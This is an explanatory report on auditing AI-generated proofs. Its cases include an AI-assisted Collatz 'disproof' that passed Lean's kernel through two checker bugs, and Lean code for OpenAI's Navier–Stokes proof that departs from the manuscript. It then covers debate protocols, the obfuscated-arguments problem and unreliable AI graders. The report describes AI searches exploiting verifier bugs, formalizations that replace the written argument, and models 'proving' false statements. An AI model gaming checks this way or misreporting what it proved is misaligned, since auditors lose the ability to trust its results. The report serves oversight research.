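On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. The code contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a version of nanoda that was about a week out of date. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is the main independent checker for Lean.

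On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that has no proof in a consistent system, and reported the problem as issue #14576. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. This history comes from de Moura's postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

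Gopinathan's reduction is a useful test for any suspicious proof. A genuine disproof of the Collatz conjecture must use facts about the Collatz procedure, so if someone can remove those facts and still prove `False`, the original proof was not a genuine disproof.

The false proof needed two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel did not fully check one part of a complicated kind of data-type definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the older version failed to check a name elsewhere. The proof passed both checkers because it used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel did not fully check. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and its developers had fixed it, about a week before anyone reported Lean's.

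It isn't clear how the AI system came to use both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

De Moura classified the Lean bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program, but that people need current versions of both. A current nanoda would have rejected the disproof, which supports his conclusion. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that comparator used with Lean's kernel alone would have accepted it.

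The developers then searched the kernel for related problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve fixes and safeguards. Most concern mistakes that could not affect comparator's users, or that were not known to be dangerous. Two fix soundness bugs that did affect those users, the Collatz bug and one other.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes two further soundness bugs in the kernel. Nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited one of them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the other using the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. Nanoda rejected both exploits. The same release fixed a memory fault that an attacker could have turned into a proof of `False`, and it required a newer version of the arithmetic library GMP, because old versions could return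 wrong results in rare cases.

The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written in response to the Collatz case, notes that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. In 2026, AI systems became able to look for them easily. This improves the checkers over time, but a proof written by such a system could rely on a bug that nobody else has found yet.

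### Why the failure rates do not multiply

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in a million. It seems to follow that both would accept only one in a million million, so that a proof which passes both is almost certainly valid. The correct formula is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the two checkers make mistakes independently. That is not a reasonable assumption for a proof that came from a search, though it would be if false proofs came from random typing errors and the checkers had nothing in common.

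A search tries many candidates and keeps whatever passes. If an AI system runs every attempt through both checkers and has found a false proof that the first one accepts, it can vary the parts that the first checker ignores until the second one accepts too. The risk then depends on whether any false proof passes both checkers and whether the search can find it, and hardly at all on the chance that a *random* false proof would pass both. The Collatz disproof had exactly this form, whether or not anyone intended it.

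A better calculation multiplies the chances that each checker *has* an exploitable bug. If each chance were 20% and the checkers were unrelated, both would have one 4% of the time. The risk would be somewhat lower than that, because a single proof would have to exploit both bugs. But checkers are often related. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its code for that kind of definition was a port of the official code. Even programmers who share no code may misread the same documentation or overlook the same rare case. In July, the official kernel and the old nanoda both turned out to have a bug.

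A second checker still helps a great deal, because it makes the search harder. According to a June 2026 slide deck from Lean, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Disagreement shows that at least one checker is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may still be wrong.

Auditors can make agreement between checkers stronger evidence by using checkers with different origins. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker written from scratch that recalculates certain facts instead of trusting those in the export file. Auditors can also use a checker that the AI system had no access to while it was searching, though this is hard to arrange when the source code of most checkers is public.

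The easiest safeguard is to run the check again later with an updated checker, which takes only machine time. A false proof that relies on a bug in the checker will fail once someone fixes the bug, so a proof that still passes after months of fixes deserves more confidence than it did at first.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

An auditor choosing checkers can compare them on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs them on the same tests. On 28 November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, including several versions of the same program and a few that look more like programming feats than serious tools, such as those written in COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

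The site groups its columns by three classes of test. A raised hand marks invalid proofs, which a checker should reject. A thumbs-up marks valid proofs, which it should accept. A shrug marks odd cases where either answer is acceptable, and these don't affect the ranking. Within each group, the columns count how often the checker was right, wrong, or declined to answer. Crashes and timeouts also count as declining.

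The site ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and after that by speed. This order suits auditing, where accepting an invalid proof defeats the purpose and rejecting a valid one wastes time. The time column gives the processor time needed to check Mathlib, calculated from the instruction count so that results from different computers are comparable.

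Some tests are whole libraries. Mathlib is the largest, at 5.9 gigabytes. There is a tutorial series of 141 small files that cover the features of Lean's logic one at a time, which helps people who are writing a new checker. Other files test a single rule that a checker might get wrong, and another set measures speed. Here are some of the results:

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs rejected (of 150) | Declined | Time for Mathlib |
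|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, 4.35.0 | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9.6 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 1 | 44 | Not completed |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 min |

Nine of the 36 checkers on Lean Kernel Arena accept at least one invalid proof. Rpylean is one of the fastest checkers on the site, but it accepts four invalid proofs, so it would be a poor choice for an audit. An AI agent wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, which accepts two invalid proofs even though Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

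A checker needs a zero in the first results column, but that isn't very strong evidence that it is sound. The 97 invalid proofs cover mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and a checker's developers can download most of the tests and fix the program until it passes. The official kernel now gets every one right, but in June 2026 it had soundness bugs that nobody had reported. The results also change as people add tests and update checkers, so, according to the site, they should be compared only within the same round of testing.

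### Checkers that come with a soundness proof

Testing can't rule out a bug that nobody has thought of, but a proof about the checker could. Con-leche and con-ron, which the Lean and Mathlib communities used on the Riemann hypothesis, both come with such a proof, relative to set theory.

A soundness proof of the checker gives stronger assurance than a clean test record. An auditor needs that assurance when the proof being checked came from a search, because a search can look for inputs that the testers missed, and the soundness proof covers those inputs too.

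Work on a verified checker began with lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported a correctness proof for parts of that kernel, and the effort had already exposed one soundness bug. But the July bug still affected lean4lean, so a partial proof does not guarantee that a checker is correct. In January 2026, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the abstract of a POPL talk, said that nobody had yet formalized the proof that Lean's logic is sound in its intended set-theoretic interpretation.

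To prove a checker sound, one interprets every statement in Lean's language as a claim about sets. One then shows that the axioms are true under this interpretation, that each rule derives only true claims from true claims, and that the checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules. `False` is not true under the interpretation, so the checker can never accept a proof of it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) limits what such a proof can achieve. Suppose a checker accepted everything that Lean's rules allow, and Lean proved, with no extra assumptions, that the checker never accepts a proof of `False`. Lean would then have proved that its own rules never lead to `False`, which means that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Lean could prove this only if it were inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything.

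A soundness proof can get around this by covering a checker for only part of Lean's logic, or by assuming something that Lean can't prove. For example, a proof relative to set theory assumes that a suitable set theory is sound. Mario Carneiro's 2019 analysis of Lean's logic indicates that covering all of it requires the usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, plus the existence of *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Mathematicians have studied these cardinals for around a century without finding a contradiction, so this is a mild assumption.

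The soundness proof also needs to be checked. The arena's tests include one called con-leche, a 669-megabyte file that presumably contains the checker's own code and soundness proof. The con-leche checker accepts this file, but that shows very little, since an unsound checker might well accept a false proof of its own soundness. The official kernel, nanoda and more than twenty other checkers also accept it, which is stronger evidence. In principle they could all share a bug, but everyone can examine this one proof over the years, and if it holds up, it supports every later audit that uses con-leche.

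Other gaps are more practical, because the soundness theorem is about source code but a computer runs a compiled program. Con-leche is written in Lean, so running it normally means trusting Lean's compiler and the supporting software that had the memory fault in August. Con-ron is written in Rust, so it avoids some of that software, but its guarantee depends on whatever connects the Rust program to the proof about it.

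A sound checker may also be unable to handle some proofs. Con-leche and con-ron each decline nine of the arena's tests, including a large real project called Cedar, so there may be proofs an auditor can't check with either. Both do accept Mathlib. Running them along with nanoda and the official kernel on a library of that size takes about 76 minutes of processor time in total, so there is little reason to rely on just one.

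## Checking the written argument: mismatch with the code, sampling and debate

Many AI-generated proofs come as both a written argument and a formal proof. Checking the formal proof supports the written argument only to the extent that the two match. Many other written arguments have no formal version, so an auditor has to check them some other way.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth forever, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The fluid forms a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit,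 while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the argument in 88 hours. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalized and verified it in Lean in 17 hours.

OpenAI released the Lean code with a 166-page manuscript, which mathematicians found very hard to read. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, called it "a terribly written paper". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

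They still thought the theorem was true. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that because the Lean code had compiled, the community seemed to agree that the result was correct. Quanta Magazine also attributed mathematicians' confidence to the Lean check.

A separate dispute is about which statement was proved. The official problem comes in four versions, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole", presumably the option to include a force. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced what Understanding AI describes as a stronger solution.

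The speed of the formalization also impressed people. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimated that formalizing the 166-page manuscript by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, compared with OpenAI's 17 hours. He used an old rule of thumb that a textbook page takes 40 hours to formalize by hand, and assumed that a research page takes 20 times as long. The comparison also assumes that the Lean code formalizes the manuscript, but four weeks after the announcement, three mathematicians reported that in places it does not.

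### A bound that changed in translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) work through two mismatches between the manuscript and the code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One involves inequality (10.19) in the manuscript.

The inequality belongs to the proof of Lemma 10.5, a uniqueness result. Solving the problem requires uniqueness because, even if one solution breaks down, another with the same starting conditions and force might stay smooth. The proof takes two solutions and shows that the difference between their velocities, w, is zero.

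To do this, the proof looks at w inside a ball of radius R, fades it out smoothly beyond the edge, and later lets R grow. The fading creates an extra term near the edge that involves the pressure, and (10.19) limits how large this term can be. Let B measure the size of w in this region and let A measure the size of its gradient, meaning how sharply w changes from point to point. C is a constant. The manuscript's limit is

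(C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + B^(3/4)/R^(3/4)]

and the limit in the Lean code is

C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4)/R^(7/4)].

The last terms are equal once you multiply out the brackets, but only Lean's first term depends on A. The Lean version does not imply the manuscript's, because if w is zero, A and B are both zero, so the manuscript's limit is zero while Lean's is C/R².

The two limits differ because the manuscript and the Lean proof use different arguments. Both express the pressure in terms of the velocities, using operators called Riesz transforms. The manuscript then cites a known theorem that these operators cannot enlarge a function too much when its size is measured by the L^(3/2) norm, one of several standard measures of size. The Lean proof splits the integral differently, so it needs only the corresponding fact for the L² norm, which is much easier to prove. But this introduces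 a derivative of w, which is where A comes from. The AI system probably took this route because using the cited theorem in Lean would have required a full proof of it.

Either limit looks good enough for the lemma. The fluid's viscosity contributes a term proportional to A² that helps the proof, and an earlier inequality in the manuscript bounds B in terms of A. If that bound is roughly proportional to A, both versions of the edge term grow more slowly than A², and the remainder vanishes as R grows. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check gives no reason to think the manuscript's version is right, though they do not claim it is wrong.

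### What the Lean proof supports

Bastounis and colleagues blame the test the AI system must pass. The system starts with a formal statement and a written proof, and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the statement. The test doesn't require the code to follow the written proof. The system can therefore replace steps that are hard to formalize, and it has to replace any that are wrong, because Lean would reject a faithful translation of them.

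As AI systems get better at mathematics, a successful formalization becomes weaker evidence that the written proof it started from is correct. A weak translator can succeed only by following the text closely, so its success is decent evidence that the text is right. But a translator strong enough to prove the theorem by itself could succeed even if the text were badly flawed.

OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. So there is little disagreement about the theorem, and OpenAI has more or less conceded the point about the manuscript. If there are two proofs, Lean checked a different one from the proof described in the 166-page manuscript.

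Nobody has reported how far the mismatch extends, so the two examples could be isolated or typical. Comparing the versions by hand is slow, and Bastounis and colleagues leave the rest of the manuscript to others. They also predict substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That prediction is based on a preliminary look, so it is weaker evidence than the two worked examples.

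An auditor should therefore report separately whether the theorem is proved and whether the written argument is correct. The first verdict depends on the formal proof and the target statement, and it is enough for someone who only wants to cite the theorem. The second depends on whether somebody has checked the argument itself, or whether it closely matches the code. Someone who wants to use inequality (10.19) in a paper about another fluid needs the second verdict, and can't get it from Lean code that proves a different inequality.

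The second verdict also matters to anyone who wants to learn from the proof. In a lecture on 9 October, Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, according to The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

Publishing habits are making the problem more common. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that Lean now works as a time-stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before they have written an explainable proof. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished. When the write-up does appear, no machine has checked it. Rute noted in December 2025 that mathematicians, especially those who don't know Lean well, were finding that AI could often convert their written proofs to Lean. Those who don't know Lean well are also the least likely to notice if the system has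 replaced their argument.

### The theorem on ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem", but the theorem behind this claim is narrower than the wording suggests.

Their example is an imaginary textbook that picks an equation from a long list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if n exists.

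Suppose the equation is x + y = n. Every n has a solution (x = n, y = 0), so there is no smallest n without one, and r is undefined. A careless translation still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, just as dividing by zero returns 0 in Lean. r is then 1, and Lean correctly proves that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

By the theorem, no program can decide, for every equation on the list, whether n exists, as long as the equations may have at least nine unknowns besides n. Deciding this is harder than the halting problem, the best-known problem that no program can solve in general. The halting problem is whether there is a moment at which a given program stops. The textbook's question is whether there is an n such that *for all* values of the unknowns the equation fails. This adds a "for all" inside the "there is", and even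 a machine that could solve the halting problem could not answer every question of this form. The paper builds similar examples with any number of alternations between "there is" and "for all". A translator that always answered correctly would have to solve all of them.

That result is correct, but it applies to a translator that must handle every text in an infinite family, either by translating it faithfully or by reporting that no translation is possible. An auditor has only one text. An author who defines n as the smallest number of some kind should prove that such a number exists, and the translator then only has to translate that proof. If the proof is missing, the translator can report a gap or add the existence of n as an explicit hypothesis. Human referees can't decide every such question either, so they ask authors for proofs.

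The theorem also doesn't explain what happened to inequality (10.19), which is perfectly clear in both versions. The acceptance test explains that much better.

### Linking the two versions with a blueprint

A blueprint is a written argument in which each lemma carries a link to its formal counterpart. Lean projects run by people have used blueprints for years, mostly to divide up the work. The standard tool, by Patrick Massot, adds a few commands to the typesetting language LaTeX. An entry might look like this:

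```
\begin{lemma}\label{lem:edge}
  \lean{pressure_edge_bound}
  \leanok
  \uses{lem:cutoff, lem:riesz}
  For every R ≥ 1, the pressure term is at most ...
\end{lemma}
```

The `\lean` command names the formal lemma, `\leanok` marks it as formalized, and `\uses` lists the lemmas it relies on. The software draws a dependency graph from these entries and colors it to show what is finished.

An auditor can use a blueprint to compare the written proof with the code lemma by lemma. If OpenAI's manuscript had linked (10.19) to its counterpart in the code, a reader could have put the two formulas side by side and seen the extra A within a minute. A program can check that the named formal lemma exists, but not that it means the same as the prose. The author adds the `\leanok` tag by hand, so it is only the author's claim that the lemma has been formalized.

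If the statements all match, every lemma in the written argument is true, even if the proof printed below it is wrong. A mistake in one proof therefore can't make a later lemma or the final theorem false.

A stricter test compares what the written proof and the formal proof use. If the prose derives Lemma 9 from Lemmas 7 and 8, an auditor can check whether the formal proof of Lemma 9 uses anything beyond those two lemmas and Mathlib. If it doesn't, Lemma 9 does follow from them, and the prose can only be wrong about how. If the formal proof also uses Lemma 30, the prose may have left out something important. A program can extract the formal dependencies, so most of this comparison can be automated.

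This establishes more when the blueprint divides the argument more finely. If a 166-page argument had only twenty linked lemmas, about eight pages of reasoning per lemma would go unchecked. The AI-written paper on copying along arithmetic progressions avoids such gaps by also linking individual proof steps.

An AI system could instead write the prose from the finished Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to check that the prose matches the code. They are right that this order offers no guarantee, but it is probably better, because the system would be describing an argument that Lean has already accepted and could record the formal name of each lemma as it went.

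### Sampling an argument that has no formal proof

Most of the main results in OpenAI's October release have no Lean formalization, so an auditor has only the written proofs to work from. One option is to check a random sample of their steps.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the auditor checks 50 of them, chosen at random. If exactly one step is wrong, the auditor has a 50/1,000, or 5%, chance of checking it. If 100 steps are wrong, the chance that all 50 checked steps are sound is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 851/951, or about 0.4%, so the auditor finds at least one error more than 99% of the time.

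| Wrong steps out of 1,000 | Chance of finding one by checking 50 | Chance of finding one by checking 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 100 | 99.6% | Practically 100% |

This makes sampling a good way to reject careless work. If a tenth of the steps are wrong, an auditor will usually find an error within the first ten or so checks, which is few enough to be practical for someone with hundreds of manuscripts to review.

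Sampling is a poor way to decide whether to accept a proof, because one fatal error invalidates it. In a 1,000-step proof with a single wrong step, an auditor would have to read 950 steps to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the auditor checks 50 randomly chosen steps and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 6% of the steps are wrong, so the proof could still contain more than 50 errors.

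These figures also assume that the reader recognizes a wrong step on seeing it, which even experts sometimes fail to do. Each step must also make sense on its own, but a step in prose may depend on notation from forty pages earlier. The author must commit to the full text before anyone draws the sample.

An auditor can improve the odds of finding an error by concentrating on the risky steps. Suppose an experienced reader can pick out 100 steps that have a 60% chance of including the error. Checking 50 of those at random finds it 30% of the time, six times as often as before. The most significant gap in the Kepler proof was in its most technical part, so this kind of judgment can help. It may help less with AI-written prose, which can sound equally confident everywhere.

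Sampling would work much better if an error in one place always caused errors in many others. Probabilistically checkable proofs have this property, but ordinary written arguments do not.

### Debate

An auditor could let an opponent of the proof choose which steps to check, instead of choosing them at random. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They intended it to work even if the judge knows much less than either system, because each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

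In a debate over a proof with 1,024 steps, one system defends the proof and the other claims that some step is wrong. The defender first states everything that the proof has established by step 512 and will need later. The challenger must then say whether the bad step comes before or after that point. If it says before, the defender states what the proof has established by step 256, and the challenger chooses again. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds a single step is left (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge reads only that step.

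If every step is valid, the challenger loses no matter which step it leads the judge to. If one step is wrong, a challenger that knows which one can lead the judge to it, whereas a sample of 50 steps would have found that error about 5% of the time. Even a proof with a million steps needs only 20 rounds.

The defender has to write out its intermediate claims in full, so that the judge can check the last step without reading the rest of the proof. This is straightforward in a formal proof but hard in prose, where authors leave much of the context unstated. A judge who misunderstands an intermediate claim may still pick the wrong winner.

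### When nobody can find the flaw

The challenger also has to know where the error is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano's "Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" (2020) describes how a dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge the mistake.

For example, suppose the defender claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. The defender says that N has no divisor from 2 up to its square root, and supports this with two claims: that there is no divisor in the lower half of that range, and that there is none in the upper half. One of these claims is false. The challenger knows that N is not prime, because fast tests can show this without finding a divisor. But to tell which claim is false, the challenger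 would have to find the divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a well-chosen number of this size. So it guesses each round, and after about 1,000 rounds the judge is left with a single candidate, which almost certainly does not divide N, and the defender wins.

The judge can't solve this by believing a challenger who says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about any long, correct proof.

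This can happen even when the defender is honest. An AI system that found its argument by searching may not have located the weak point, or detected that there is one.

A written proof that is complete on the page is a much easier case because an AI challenger can read every step, even in a 166-page manuscript. It will miss the error only if it reads the bad step without recognizing it. The obfuscated-arguments problem returns when a step is itself a large claim with no proof on the page, such as one introduced by "a routine computation shows". The defender then has to supply a new argument for that step during the debate, and that argument may be far too long for anyone to search.

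### Two replies to the problem

In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might need an unrealistic amount of computation to find the winning move. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives rules under which the honest debater can win with an amount of computation that stays manageable as the argument gets longer, even against a dishonest debater with far more computing power. The judge still has to examine only a small part of the argument.

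The 2023 result assumes that the argument can be expressed as an explicit procedure short enough for the honest side to carry out. Some steps may rely on human judgment, but a definite procedure must connect them. A written proof with all its steps spelled out fits this assumption fairly well. The argument about N doesn't, because carrying it out would mean trying every possible divisor, which would take far longer than the age of the universe.

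*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, deals more directly with arguments too large to carry out. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that claim.

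In the example of N, the estimator can give every part of the range almost the same small chance of containing a divisor. To win, the prover would have to find a part where this estimate is clearly wrong. But the prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, so the flaw no longer gives it an advantage.

This protocol requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the probability of the conclusion very much. This seriously limits its use in mathematics. Suppose a proof has 1,024 necessary steps whose errors are independent. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole proof has about a 90% chance. At 99.9% per step, this drops to 36%. An estimator is unlikely to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9% for a single step, yet that difference greatly changes the verdict on the proof. The protocol seems better suited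 to conclusions supported in several independent ways than to a proof in which every step is necessary.

Both papers prove theorems about idealized debaters, and the experimental evidence is more limited. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones. Debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On other tasks, including mathematics, it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The models were much weaker than today's, so the experiment is worth repeating on real proofs.

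### AI systems as graders

A simpler approach is to have one AI system read and grade the whole argument. Early results were poor. In *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, people graded AI-written solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. Two AI models that graded the same solutions inflated the scores by up to a factor of 20.

Automatic graders improved quickly, but a grader can be good for ranking AI systems and still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular proof is right, because errors on individual proofs can cancel out in an average. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic grader on olympiad-style proofs. The average scores it gave to different AI systems correlated with the human averages at 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But when models graded individual proofs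 from a set of 1,000 on a four-grade scale, the most accurate model matched the human expert's grade only a little over half the time.

GPT-5's 90.8% accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus looks better, but the benefit depends on how many of the submitted proofs are correct. Suppose a grader with this accuracy is equally likely to misjudge a correct proof and an incorrect one, and 10 out of 100 submitted proofs are correct. It accepts about 9 of the correct proofs and about 8 of the 90 incorrect ones, so only about half of the proofs it accepts are correct. If 90 of the 100 were correct, about 99% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

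*QEDBench* (2026) compared seven AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs. Four of the judges were too generous, by an average of 0.18 to 0.36 points on a scale where the best system's proofs averaged 0.91. This kind of bias is worse for an auditor than random noise because it makes the judges err mostly by accepting bad proofs.

AI graders have also failed to judge whether Lean code matches its source. In the spring of 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who looked at a book for which Meta reported that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements. He could not find one without a fatal error.

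The same paper has a more encouraging example. When asked about inequality (10.19), GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to identify both the changed limit and the changed argument. But it had been told which inequality to look at and that a mistranslation was suspected, and models tend to go along with what a question assumes. In *BrokenMath* (2025), when GPT-5 was asked to prove a false statement, it produced a "proof" 29% of the time. So the example shows that Astra can explain a mismatch that someone has already noticed, but not how often it would find one unprompted or report one that isn't there.

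Most of these measurements used models older than the ones now writing the proofs, and newer graders are probably better. But a grader's error rate may be higher on proofs that an AI system revised until a grader accepted them than on ordinary proofs. As with proof checkers, the auditor should use a grader that the author did not use.

It also helps to ask the grader to locate any error it finds, not just give a verdict. A person can often check a claim like "the inequality in step 212 fails when x is negative" in a few minutes, while checking "I found no errors" means reviewing the whole argument again.

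An auditor can also test a grader by planting errors in a copy of the manuscript, much as the DeepMind researchers put old bugs back into Signal's code. If the grader finds only 12 of 20 planted errors, its failure to find any in the original is weak evidence that the original is correct. Finding all 20 would make that evidence stronger, although natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. The auditor should also count false alarms, since a grader that flags too many lines could find all 20 too.

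## Shortening a proof: methods, results and limits

A shorter proof helps people who have to read it, maintain it or compare it with a written argument. An auditor who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need one, because checkers can already handle millions of lines. "Shorter" can refer to the source text, the finished proof that the kernel receives, or the time it takes to check, and shortening one can lengthen another.

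### Four ways to shorten a formal proof

The simplest way to shorten a proof is to delete steps that do nothing. Lean comes with linters, programs that flag suspicious code, such as a tactic that leaves the proof as it was. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that deletes such tactics, along with intermediate claims that nothing refers to. The tool makes repeated passes, because deleting one claim can leave another unused, and it undoes any pass that breaks the proof.

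Deletion alone usually doesn't shorten a proof much. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used a linter to cut the average length of 194 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 334 tokens to 302. Their full system cut it to 75. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that deleting unused code removed only about 8% of the Riemann hypothesis proof, while a rewrite removed over 99%.

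The second way is to turn repeated steps into a shared lemma. Suppose a proof contains the same p-step argument u times. Writing it out each time takes u × p steps. A lemma takes p steps for its proof, one for each use and one more to name it, so Aryal counts it as worthwhile only if

(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

Moving a 20-step argument that is used three times into a lemma reduces 60 steps to 24. A lemma saves nothing for a three-step argument used twice, and a lemma used only once always makes the proof the kernel checks slightly longer.

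By Aryal's measure, OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of the savings available from sharing repeated steps, compared with 73% for Mathlib. Much of this gap comes from automation, which generates repetitive steps that no author could name. On proofs that use no automation, OpenAI's figure is 55% and Mathlib's is 86%. People also miss savings in the proofs they write. For example, Mathlib's proof that a particular eight-by-eight matrix has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps with its lemmas removed, and the author's lemmas don't reduce that number. Naming the repeated parts would reduce it to 21,052.

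Such large savings are rare. When Mathlib's proofs are written out without lemmas, sharing repeated parts could halve the length of only about 2% of them. Aryal counts only exact repeats, so a general lemma that covers several similar arguments could save more. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes AI agents that extract fragments from generated proofs and turn them into separate theorems.

The third way is to replace explicit steps with automation. Gu and colleagues give the example of a theorem that if x is a negative integer and 24x leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 1,199, then x is at most −449. The original proof checked every value from −448 to −1. The shortened proof is a single call to `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, and runs in 0.5 seconds instead of 2.5.

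Proofs can also get shorter when someone improves a tactic. The slides from Lean describe `grind`, which keeps a list of known facts, merges expressions it has shown to be equal, and passes parts of the problem to specialized solvers. The kernel still checks the result.

The fourth way is to find a better definition or a new idea. This can shorten a proof far more than the other three, but it is the hardest to do on demand.

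### Four proofs of one sum

The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 is 500,500. Here are four ways to prove it in a proof assistant:

| Proof | Source text | Kernel's proof | Work to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out all 999 additions | About 1,000 lines | Long | Moderate |
| Have a tactic write them out | 1 line | Long | Moderate, plus the time the tactic takes |
| Have the kernel calculate the sum | 1 line | Very short | Grows with the number of terms |
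| Prove that 1 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, then set n = 1,000 | A few lines | Short | Small |

The second and third proofs have equally short source text, but their kernel proofs differ greatly in size. The third has the shortest kernel proof, yet the kernel still has to do all the additions. If the sum went up to a million, the first three proofs would take at least a thousand times as much work, while the fourth would hardly change.

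The fourth proof is also the only one that shows a reader why the answer is 500,500 and how to find similar sums. The one-line proofs give only the name of a tactic. A reader who wants the reasoning would have to use Lean to display the tactic's steps, which might be a thousand additions.

An independent checker working from a proof export doesn't have to run the tactics, so a shortened proof can take much longer to compile but not much longer to check this way.

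### Experiments with AI systems

ImProver (2024), by Riyaz Ahuja, Jeremy Avigad, Prasad Tetali and Sean Welleck, was an early system for rewriting Lean proofs with a language model. It gave GPT-4o the state of the proof after each step, along with Lean's error messages. Gu and colleagues say this approach can shorten human-written proofs but is ineffective on the very long proofs that AI provers generate.

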